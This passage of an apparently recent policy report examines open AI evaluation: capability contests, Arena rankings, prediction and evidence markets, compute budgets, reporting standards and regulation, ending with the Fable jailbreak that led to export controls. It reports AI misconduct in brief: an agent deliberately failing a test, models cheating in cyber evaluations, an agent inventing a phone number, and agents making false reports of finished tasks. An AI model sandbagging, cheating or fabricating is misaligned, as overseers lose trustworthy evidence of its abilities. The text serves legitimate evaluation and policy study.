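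AI can also help with the checking, but it still misjudges what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that in November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an AI service that searches open-source software for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. If a bounty paid for each claim that an AI judge accepted, entrants would soon learn to describe bugs as vulnerabilities.

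The most useful lesson from curl is to check submissions automatically before anyone reads them. The project has had no flood of bad pull requests (proposed changes to its code), although people can write these with AI too. About 200 automatic checks run on each one, and nobody on the team needs to read it until it passes. Elicitation contests can work the same way if entrants submit an agent that the operator can run, because a worthless agent gets a low score. Calls for examples of misbehaviour are more exposed to bad entries, though requiring entries to be reproducible, as Palisade did, reduces the problem.

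Automatic checks still cost money when they involve a frontier model. ARC Prize spent $19,000 on its cheaper test of GPT-6 Astra, so running 100 entries at that price would cost $1.9 million. The operator could first run every entry on a random 5% of the tasks, for about $95,000, and then run the best five in full for another $95,000. The short test would sometimes eliminate the best agent by chance. To reduce that risk, the operator could let a rejected team pay for a full run and refund the cost if the agent beat the best verified score.

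## Can voters or traders judge what a model can do?

An operator can score agents on hidden tasks only if somebody has written the tasks and a program can mark them. But people ask AI models for many things that no program can reliably mark, such as a letter of complaint or an explanation of a contract. An operator can instead pool many people's judgements by letting the public vote on which of two answers is better or letting traders bet on which model is best.

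### From votes to a ranking

The best-known public vote is on Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Celebrating Community Impact*, published when the site was called LMArena, reports more than 3 million votes on over 400 public models in roughly the site's first two years.

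A model's share of wins would be a poor measure, because a model that met weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score R and assumes that voters prefer model A to model B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Arena calculates the set of scores that best fits all the votes. Two models with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 100 points means that voters prefer the higher-scoring model 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means they prefer it 51% of the time.

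*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind this calculation. The votes must be an unbiased sample. If voters prefer model A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. A chain of comparisons must connect every model to every other.

Voters also respond to things other than quality. When Arena began showing paired answers in the middle of ordinary chats, it found that people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been using. Arena has corrected for both effects since May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

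Voters' lack of knowledge is harder to correct for. Somebody who asks for a proof they cannot follow can only vote on how convincing it looks. Arena publishes a separate ranking for expert-level requests, but these make up only 5.5% of the total. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

### Private tests and the best of many scores

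Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that a few companies had been testing many unreleased versions of their models on Arena under code names. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. The companies did not have to publish the results. Singh and colleagues found no academic lab that had done the same.

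A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score gains in two ways. First, every score contains some random error, and the highest of many scores is likely to have benefited from it. Second, the versions really differ, and the company can pick the one voters like most.

Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also ran a simulation, but the paper gives incompatible results for it: a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

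Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the two scores for the identical models were within each other's margins of error.

A rough calculation supports Arena on the size of the effect. If a model faces evenly matched opponents with known scores, the standard error of its score after n votes is about 347/√n points. That is 6 points after 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 identical versions would gain about 14 points from luck. But Arena requires only 1,000 votes for a score, and at that number the best of 27 identical versions would gain about 22 points, which could easily change the order of closely ranked models. Arena's point about margins of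 error does not answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two scores benefits from that error.

Collecting new votes removes the luck but not the second advantage. Arena argues that any large gain must come from a better model and that helping companies find their best model is good, but this is true only if "best" means most popular with voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta had not made clear that its first Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. Arena then added the version the public could download.

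The companies also receive visitors' requests, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show how far a model would climb in the public vote. The objection is fair, but the pattern is still a warning, because a model that improves only on one site's requests has mostly learned how to score well on that site.

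Arena also disputed the share of comparisons that went to open models. It put the share at 40.9% and said the researchers had put it at 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only models whose developers publish the training code and data as well as the weights. Adding models whose developers publish only the weights brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Neither side is neutral. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. Arena, valued at $1.7 billion, takes money from companies it ranks, according to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*.

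Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table sets them beside Arena's rules of 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena sends the results of unreleased models to the developer alone, and the developer may withdraw a model during the test |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Any developer may test several, as far as Arena has capacity |
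| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No set shares |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty the most | Usually equal chances for each public model, with more for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores from anonymous pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with lucky scores if readers wait for the label to be removed, but it does not show how many versions the developer tried.

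Choosing the best of many versions is acceptable in itself, and elicitation depends on it. But anyone who does this should test the winner again on new data and report how many versions they tried.

### How a market turns bets into probabilities

A careless visitor's vote counts as much as an expert's. In a prediction market, people who are more confident can risk more money, which they lose if they are wrong. Traders buy shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If a share in "model A will score higher than model B" costs 62 cents, the price implies a chance of about 62%.

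A small market may have nobody willing to take the other side of a bet. The economist Robin Hanson solved this with the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which the operator is always ready to trade at a price set by a formula. Let q_i be the number of shares sold in model i, and let b be a number that the operator chooses. The operator calculates

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(q_n/b))

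and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of the next small fraction of a share in model i, per share, is the slope of C:

p_i = e^(q_i/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(q_n/b))

The prices always add up to 1, so traders can read them as probabilities.

For example, in a market on two models with b = 100, in dollars, both prices start at 0.50 and C starts at 100 ln 2, or about 69.3. A trader who buys 50 shares in model A raises C to 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1), or about 97.4, and pays the difference, about $28. The price of A rises to 0.62. If A wins, the trader receives $50 and makes about $22; otherwise, the trader loses the $28.

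Somebody who believes that A has a 62% chance does best to stop there, because further shares would cost more than they expect to get back. Somebody who believes 80% would keep buying until the price reached 0.80. In general, a trader's profit is

b ln(new price of the winner / old price of the winner)

which is highest on average when the new price equals the trader's true belief.

The operator can lose at most C(0), which is b ln n. By the end, it has collected C(q) − C(0) and owes $1 for each share in the winning model, and C(q) can never be smaller than the number of shares sold in any one model. With b = 100, the limit is about $69 for two models and about $230 for ten. The operator pays this money for information, as in Abernethy and Frongillo's payments for improvement.

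A larger b makes the price harder to move and increases the possible loss. With b = 10, the same purchase of 50 shares would push the price of A from 0.50 to 0.99.

### Evidence markets

An ordinary prediction market needs an event, such as an election, to settle the bets, but no such event can show which model is better at tax law. The price also doesn't show why traders bet as they did. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes addressing both problems by letting traders submit test questions, with answers, as well as bets.

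Everyone can see the accepted questions. Once traders have supplied a set number, K, the operator counts what share of them each model answered correctly. It then draws the winner in a lottery that gives a better chance to models with higher scores. For two models with scores θ_A and θ_B, the chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)/τ))

where τ, the "temperature", sets how random the lottery is. A low temperature nearly always picks the higher score, and a high one is close to a coin toss.

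To pay for questions, the operator lowers b as their total quality rises. A trader's payment becomes

(new b) × ln(new price of the winner) − (old b) × ln(old price of the winner)

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so a smaller b makes the first term less negative and gives the trader more. Suppose a batch of questions lowers b from 100 to 90 while both prices stay at 0.50. The submitter earns about $7 whichever model wins. If the prices had instead stayed at 0.95 and 0.05, and the submitter agreed with those odds, the same batch would earn about $2 on average. People therefore earn the most for evidence when traders are most uncertain, and they can earn money by writing questions without placing a bet.

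Hossain and colleagues prove that the operator's loss can't exceed the starting value of b times ln n, the same limit as in Hanson's market. They also prove that a trader does best by reporting their true belief, whatever questions they have submitted. If an outside event settles the bets, the trader also does best by submitting all their questions.

The guarantee is weaker when the questions settle the bets, because a trader could bet on model A and withhold questions that A gets wrong. Hossain and colleagues prove that the operator can make the possible gain from this as small as they like by setting a high enough temperature.

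A high temperature also makes the result less meaningful. Suppose one trader holds ten of the 100 questions needed to settle a two-model market that starts with b = 100. To guarantee that this trader can't gain more than $1 by withholding questions, the formula in the proof requires a temperature of about 41. In the lottery, a model that answered every question correctly would then beat one that answered none only 50.6% of the time. The formula covers the worst case, and real gains from withholding may be much smaller, so a lower temperature might work in practice, though nobody has proved that it would.

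Hossain and colleagues answer that the lottery only decides who gets paid, and that a sponsor can ignore it and look at the models' scores on the collected questions. The market is then mainly a way to pay for a test, and its price is of little use as a measure of ability. The proof also counts only what traders earn inside the market. If a government used the scores to decide whether to restrict a model, the model's developer would have a much stronger reason to influence which questions the test included.

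The proofs also assume that traders already have their questions and spend nothing on writing them, although good questions are expensive, as the prizes for Humanity's Last Exam showed. They assume that each trader visits the market only once, but a trader who planned to return could gain by misleading the others first. Finally, they assume that traders can withhold questions but cannot invent false ones.

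An AI judge rejects questions that are irrelevant, wrong or repeated. Other traders then have a limited time to object. They bid for the right to object by offering a deposit, and the winner writes a counter-argument. The judge then decides again, taking the argument into account. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the deposit back with a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses the deposit. Hossain and colleagues considered having other traders vote on each question, but traders with money on model A would have a reason to reject questions that A gets wrong.

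The deposits discourage frivolous objections, but the same judge decides the appeal. If it is wrong about a subject, a correct objection may fail and cost the challenger money, and other experts will learn not to object. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure, but expect better models to make fewer errors.

The scoring could also reward questions with wrong official answers. In the version for comparing models, a question's value is the number of models that get it wrong divided by the number that get it right. With ten models, a question that only one can answer is worth 9, a question that nine can answer is worth about 0.1, and a question that none can answer is worth nothing. If the official answer is wrong and only one model gives it, the question would get the top value of 9. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam had a similar weakness.

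AI models might eventually do some of the trading. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models to predict whether six others would answer simple mathematics and logic questions correctly. The predictions were right 79.1% of the time when the three models only predicted and 81.5% when they also bet play money, a difference that could be due to chance. The size of the bets was more informative, as 168 of the 170 predictions with the largest bets were right, compared with 74% of those with the smallest.

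The betting models' results do not show much insight into individual questions. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38%. Always predicting success for the first four and failure for the other two would have been right 86% of the time. The betting models reached that level only in the last of four rounds, after seeing the earlier results.

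### Real bets on AI rankings

People bet real money on AI models through Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people trade mainly with each other. Kalshi has offered these bets since 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*. Raab (2025) put trading in AI markets at around $20 million for August 2025.

Many of these markets pay out according to Arena's ranking, so they share its faults. A trader who thinks voters overrate a model should still bet on it if voters are likely to keep overrating it. The outcome can also depend on which Arena score a contract uses. One that Struct lists, on whether Google's next Gemini model would score at least 1510, uses the score with "style control" off, so it isn't adjusted for effects such as the length and formatting of answers.

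Prices in these markets seem to follow public news more than they reveal hidden abilities. At the start of April 2026, traders gave Anthropic a 54% chance of having the top model at the end of the month. After Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the price rose to 93.5%, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April*. By then, Polymarket's traders had exchanged $11.77 million on the question, but the large rise came only when everyone could try the model.

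Traders can also correct a mistake quickly. Raab describes a day trader who made $10,000 in a few hours in August 2025 by betting against OpenAI's GPT-5, after noticing that others had misread a ranking site. Such corrections help anyone who relies on the price, but this trader profited by reading a public page more carefully, not by testing the model.

More specialised questions attract very little money. Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini Pro model added to the Arena Leaderboard* tracks a contract that had about $707 available for trading. Its price fell by 31 percentage points in 24 hours, while traders exchanged only $159. The Gemini contract on Struct had 20 traders. Volume varies a great deal even in the main monthly market. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* gives a combined $1.95 million for November 2026. Regulators would mostly want answers to specialised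 questions, such as whether a model can find a certain kind of software flaw, so they should expect markets more like the small ones.

A thin market is cheap to manipulate. In Hanson's market, with the liquidity parameter b set to $100, pushing a price from 0.50 to 0.90 costs about $161. A developer facing a costly release delay could easily afford that. Raising b to $1 million would raise the cost of the same push to $1.6 million, but the operator would risk losing up to $693,000 on a single question. Better-informed traders would profit by pushing the price back, so manipulation works best when only the developer knows the truth.

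### Insiders

The people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for its developer. In December 2025, a few accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The trades looked suspicious, but they don't prove that an insider made them.

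OpenAI later fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not say what the trades were.

In May 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with fraud and money laundering over bets on Polymarket. According to Fortune (2026), they allege that the engineer used Google's unpublished data on the year's most-searched people. The same charges would fit a bet on a confidential AI test result equally well, though this case did not involve AI models. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) advises companies to check that their rules on confidentiality and personal trading cover prediction markets.

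Arena's private tests give developers another source of inside information, because Arena tells them how their unreleased models scored while outsiders are betting on the same ranking. Developers also decide when to release a model, and so whether the model will count in a given month.

Semafor's *The digital casinos need pit bosses* notes that insiders push prices towards the right answer but drive away ordinary users and the large trading firms that would take the other side of bets. A market that tolerated insiders might therefore become more accurate for a while and then run out of people to trade with. Requiring a developer to report its test results is a simpler way for a regulator to learn what the developer's staff know.

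### Rankings and dangerous abilities

A regulator may need to know the best performance anyone could get from a model on dangerous tasks. Arena does not measure this, because its visitors mostly ask for ordinary help and see what the models do under the settings on offer. They do not build a scaffold or make a hundred attempts.

Arena's newer rankings are based on something closer to real work. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, records what happens when people use agents, including whether they download the resulting files or have to ask again. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which covers failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is finished. A regulator could use the index to learn how often agents misbehave in everyday use, but it does not show the worst they could do.

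Even these signals need checking. Until October, one of Agent Arena's scores measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model that never failed earned no credit. Arena found the error and changed the score to count failures.

A ranking also only compares models with one another. If all ten leading models could break into a hospital's network, they might share first place, and a government would still need to act on all of them. An evidence market would make this problem worse, because people gain nothing by submitting a question that all the models can answer. The market's questions and answers are also public, which is unacceptable for a test of biological weapons knowledge, for example.

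Traders could instead bet on a level of performance, such as whether any team will get a particular model to score at least 80% on a hidden set of hacking tasks by 1 March. The operator would run the entries and settle the bets on the result. A low price for "yes" would not prove that the model lacked the ability, because "no" would also pay out if nobody tried hard enough.

Such a market would also serve as an elicitation bounty. If the price of "yes" were 0.10 and b were $10,000, a team with a working agent could buy shares until the price was close to 1 and then submit the agent, for a profit of about $23,000. The less likely success seemed, the more the team would earn by proving it possible. But if the price of "yes" were 0.90 because everyone expected one team to succeed, that team could earn the same amount by buying "no" and never entering, as long as no other team reached 80%. The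 operator would have to ban entrants from betting on failure and find a way to detect bets they placed through friends.

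## Can a laboratory or a government rely on the results?

An entrant who gets a model to do a task shows the developer that the model can do it with that scaffold, budget and amount of human help. If nobody succeeds, the developer learns little unless it knows how hard people tried and how likely they were to succeed if the model was capable of it.

### What a failure is worth

Suppose a model has a hidden ability, and each team that looks for it has an independent 2% chance of finding it. The chance that all n teams miss it is 0.98ⁿ, which is 87% for seven teams (the number of agents in Palisade's first contest) and 13% for 100. The operator would need 149 teams to bring that chance below 5%.

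Teams that use the same methods tend to miss the same abilities. Suppose half of all hidden abilities need a tool that no team has, and each team has a 4% chance of finding each of the others. The average chance is still 2%, but adding teams helps less. The table also shows what a regulator should conclude after every team has failed, assuming the regulator first thought there was an even chance that the model had the ability.

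| Teams that all fail | Chance of missing a real ability, independent teams | Chance of missing it, shared blind spot | Remaining chance that the ability exists, independent teams | Remaining chance, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 87% | 88% | 46% | 47% |
| 100 | 13% | 51% | 12% | 34% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | 50% | Under 0.1% | 33% |

The blind spot makes little difference with seven teams, because they would probably miss the ability even without it, but with 1,000 teams it accounts for nearly all the remaining doubt.

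Nobody knows how likely a team is to elicit an ability that a real model has. An operator could estimate this chance by including tasks that its staff have already got the model to solve with an unpublished scaffold. If three of 100 teams solve such a task, failure on the other tasks is weak evidence that the model can't do them. Even this estimate is probably too high, because abilities that nobody has found are likely to be harder to elicit than those the staff found.

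Elicitation is only one of the conditions that *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets for treating a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety. The evaluators must also have thought of every way the model could cause harm, and have chosen tasks that any dangerous model could do. A larger contest does little to meet either condition. If the main danger is fraud by email but the operator sets only hacking puzzles, the contest will miss that danger however many teams enter.

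Barnett and Thiergart think that if evaluators had better access to a model than the public, they might be able to justify claiming that they had drawn out as much of its capability as criminals could. For example, they could test a version without safety training and fine-tune it (train it further) for the task. Entrants in an open contest often have only public access, so a criminal with more skill, time or money might succeed where they failed.

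The claim is harder to justify for a model that might cause harm on its own. Evaluators would need to draw out performance close to the model's true limit, but the model might fail on purpose, as one agent did in Palisade's misalignment bounty.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If the justifications were inadequate, development of high-risk systems would stop. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify a claim that testing has brought out a model's full autonomous abilities, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly might have to stop such development now. Seeing the assumptions would still help a regulator who was unwilling to do that.

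Successes need checking too, because AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's earlier *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 records of test runs and found refusals and faulty tools, either of which can make a capable model fail. An operator should therefore read the records of surprising failures as well as those of the winners.

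### How much computing the test allowed

A low limit on computing can make every team miss the same ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimated the longest hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

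Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's hacking suite only with at least 10 million tokens. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, required at least 30 million. If 100 teams had each stopped at 10 million tokens, they would probably all have failed these tasks, and the operator might have mistaken their agreement for strong evidence that the models could not do them.

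AISI found that in both hacking and software engineering, the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in line with the time a person needs to do it. A task that takes a person an hour uses millions of tokens, and one that takes a week uses billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the extended attacks that a government may worry about most.

The token limit also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A government that relied on the lower limit would think it had more time to prepare than it did.

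Higher token limits need not be expensive. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 per run at 50 million tokens and a maximum below $60. At that average, running each of 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,550, less than half of Palisade's prize pool. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model's success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That difference could determine whether a developer has to add safeguards.

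Extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main tests with and without telling the model whether each answer was correct, and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. The scores with feedback are more informative about hacking, because a hacker can see whether a break-in worked. For medical advice, the scores without feedback are more informative, because a patient may not learn that the advice was wrong until it is too late.

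AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows how performance changes with the computing budget. If the curve is still rising at the end of the test, the final score is only a lower bound. It is also trying to find "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a model stops reaching harder tasks. Contest operators could help build such curves by recording how many tokens each agent has used when it solves a challenge.

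### What a usable report contains

A laboratory or government can judge an open result only if the operator reports the conditions that produced it. The table lists the minimum.

| Subject | What to report | Likely mistake if the report omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, test date, reasoning mode and other settings | Treating an old model's failure as a limit of current AI |
| Scaffold | Code or a full description, including the tools | Crediting the model with a solution that a person built in |
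| Computing | Tokens, time and cost per attempt, and any limits | Mistaking a short test for a lack of ability |
| Human help | Each intervention and the reason for it | Mistaking a person's guidance for autonomy |
| Attempts | Number of tries, feedback between them, and how the team chose its final answer | Mistaking one success in 50 for a reliable skill |
| Human comparison group | Who took part, how many tried and how long they had | Mistaking a win over beginners for expert performance |

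AISI's chemistry and biology tests show why the comparison group matters. AISI reports that people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology questions. A reader who did not know this could mistake a model's score of 50% for a poor result.

Researchers often omit even basic facts. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full papers they audited gave the date of the tests. They propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which they want journals to enforce and funders to make a condition of grants.

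Small shortfalls in how a model is tested can accumulate. A test that gets 95% of the best possible performance in each of nine respects, such as the choice of tools and the reasoning mode, would capture 63% of the model's ability overall (0.95⁹). At 90% in each respect, it would capture 39%. This assumes that the shortfalls are independent, but a larger computing budget can sometimes make up for a poor scaffold.

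If nobody succeeds, the report also needs to include the number of teams that made a serious attempt, the hours and tokens they spent, and the methods they tried. Teams have little reason to write up their failures, so the operator may need to pay them a small fee to do it.

### Contests and the alternatives

A contest is one of several ways to get a second opinion on a model. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argue for giving an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and closely studying what it does. In their trial, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store.

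The agent wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes for $25, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent spent about $975 more checking whether Apple had decided. People intervened five times, but only once because of the agent's own shortcomings, when it could not find login details it had already received. The agent also gave Apple an invented phone number, which appeared in the log but would not have appeared in a simple record of success or failure.

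Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was being evaluated. They argue that this does not undermine a successful capability test, because the agent still did the task. If it had failed, they would have had to consider whether it had tried.

The table compares this method with an open contest, elicitation by a developer's or institute's own staff, and paying chosen experts.

| | Open contest | In-house elicitation | Expert contract | Open-world evaluation |
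|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $7,500 in prizes for Palisade's two contests, plus staff and entrants' unpaid time | Salaries and computing | £100–£200 an hour at the rates AISI offered in 2024 | About $1,000 for the app and $20,000 for an Anthropic project to build a C compiler, plus staff time |
| Speed | Two to five days of competition, plus preparation | One to two weeks in AISI's early plans | 15–150 hours per evaluation, going by AISI's expected payments | Ten days for the app, mostly spent waiting |
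| Coverage | Many methods, usually on tasks that a program can mark | One team's methods, often with better access to the model | The methods of people the buyer knows to hire | One task in depth, including real-world obstacles |
| Repeatability | Good for a saved agent, poor for the whole contest because entrants change | Good if staff keep the same set-up | Good if the buyer also gets the code | Poor, because websites and other conditions change |

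A developer would learn most by combining public contests with its own tests. Contestants can find a scaffold that the developer's staff had not considered. The staff can then run that scaffold on hidden tasks, with a larger budget and without the model's safeguards, and repeat the test on the next model.

An open-world evaluation is more useful when the danger involves many steps and systems that a benchmark cannot reproduce. It is a poor way to rank models, because results may vary more between two runs of the same agent than between two different agents. Kapoor and colleagues recommend doing trial runs to find faults in the set-up, monitoring the agent live, and publishing its logs so that outsiders can check the conclusions. Contest operators could adopt all three practices.

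### Company thresholds and the law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that relies on capability evaluations. According to Barnett and Thiergart, a company first lists ways a model could cause harm and designs tasks to stand in for them. It then tries to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the company takes a specified action, such as not releasing it.

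An outside team's success would be just as good a reason to act, but this procedure does not require the company to check whether any outside team has succeeded.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose any involvement of third-party evaluators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, but they do not have to use such evaluators.

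In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 53 that required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own safety rules. The enacted law has no such requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without robust outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Open evaluation could help, because a contest result that contradicted a developer's published assessment would give the state a reason to investigate.

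The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires the state Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from members of the public as well as from developers. However, a contest entry that demonstrates a new ability without causing harm may not count as an incident.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's SB 53 as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and government checks their claims. They think the state will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem for this to work. They report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act likewise puts its main duties on large developers, which must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to hold an open contest or respond to the result of one.

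The EU's code of practice leaves more room for open findings. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies may comply in other ways, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

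Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must keep monitoring their models after release. The code suggests methods such as bug bounties and community-driven evaluations. Signatories must consider what they learn when identifying risks, and the findings can lead to a broader or new risk assessment. A result from an open evaluation could therefore lead to new safeguards, but the company chooses the monitoring methods and assesses the risks itself.

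Signatories must also consider relevant information from the EU's AI Office, its scientific panel and other initiatives that the office has endorsed for this purpose. Companies would have much more reason to consider results from an open programme with that endorsement than from an ordinary contest.

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes the code's requirement that companies appoint independent external evaluators for major assessments, such as those before release. A company is exempt if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. Each company must also describe whether and how other outside input affects its release decisions, but it could apparently comply by stating that it has no process for using such input.

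A US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA), according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may volunteer access to these models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains. Officials could use contest results to improve the classified benchmarks, but outside teams cannot try to beat benchmarks they are not allowed to see.

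### The decisions on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, ten days after that order, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models following a finding by outsiders. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. The department required a licence for access by any foreign person. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

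According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested on the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, Amazon had found a gap in Fable's safeguards but had not shown that the gap gave access to exceptional hacking ability. Any report of a dangerous result should include this kind of comparison, because it shows how much the model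 adds to what people can already do.

Officials and journalists disagree about how much the government's own tests influenced the decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and were not required to.

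Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a much smaller role for CAISI. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Both accounts could be accurate if CAISI supplied an analysis and others decided on other grounds. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments that June.

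Officials also gave reasons that went beyond test results. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that one legal ground for the order was the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get access. A capability test can show what such users could do with a model, but not how likely they are to get it.

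The government withdrew the controls on 30 June. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the government's letter cited Anthropic's commitments to report security risks and to work with the government on future releases, and reserved the right to restore the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the original and updated safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, CAISI's view of the original safeguards does not explain why the government imposed the controls.

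The episode shows that one outside finding can affect a government decision within days, but Amazon's finding reached officials through the company's chief executive. An independent researcher with the same evidence would probably have struggled to get their attention. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne where people can report ways to get around Fable's cyber safeguards.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, based on Anthropic's evidence. The scale would help officials compare findings from different sources, but the draft does not set a score at which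 a government should restrict a model.

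## Who should be allowed to test which models?

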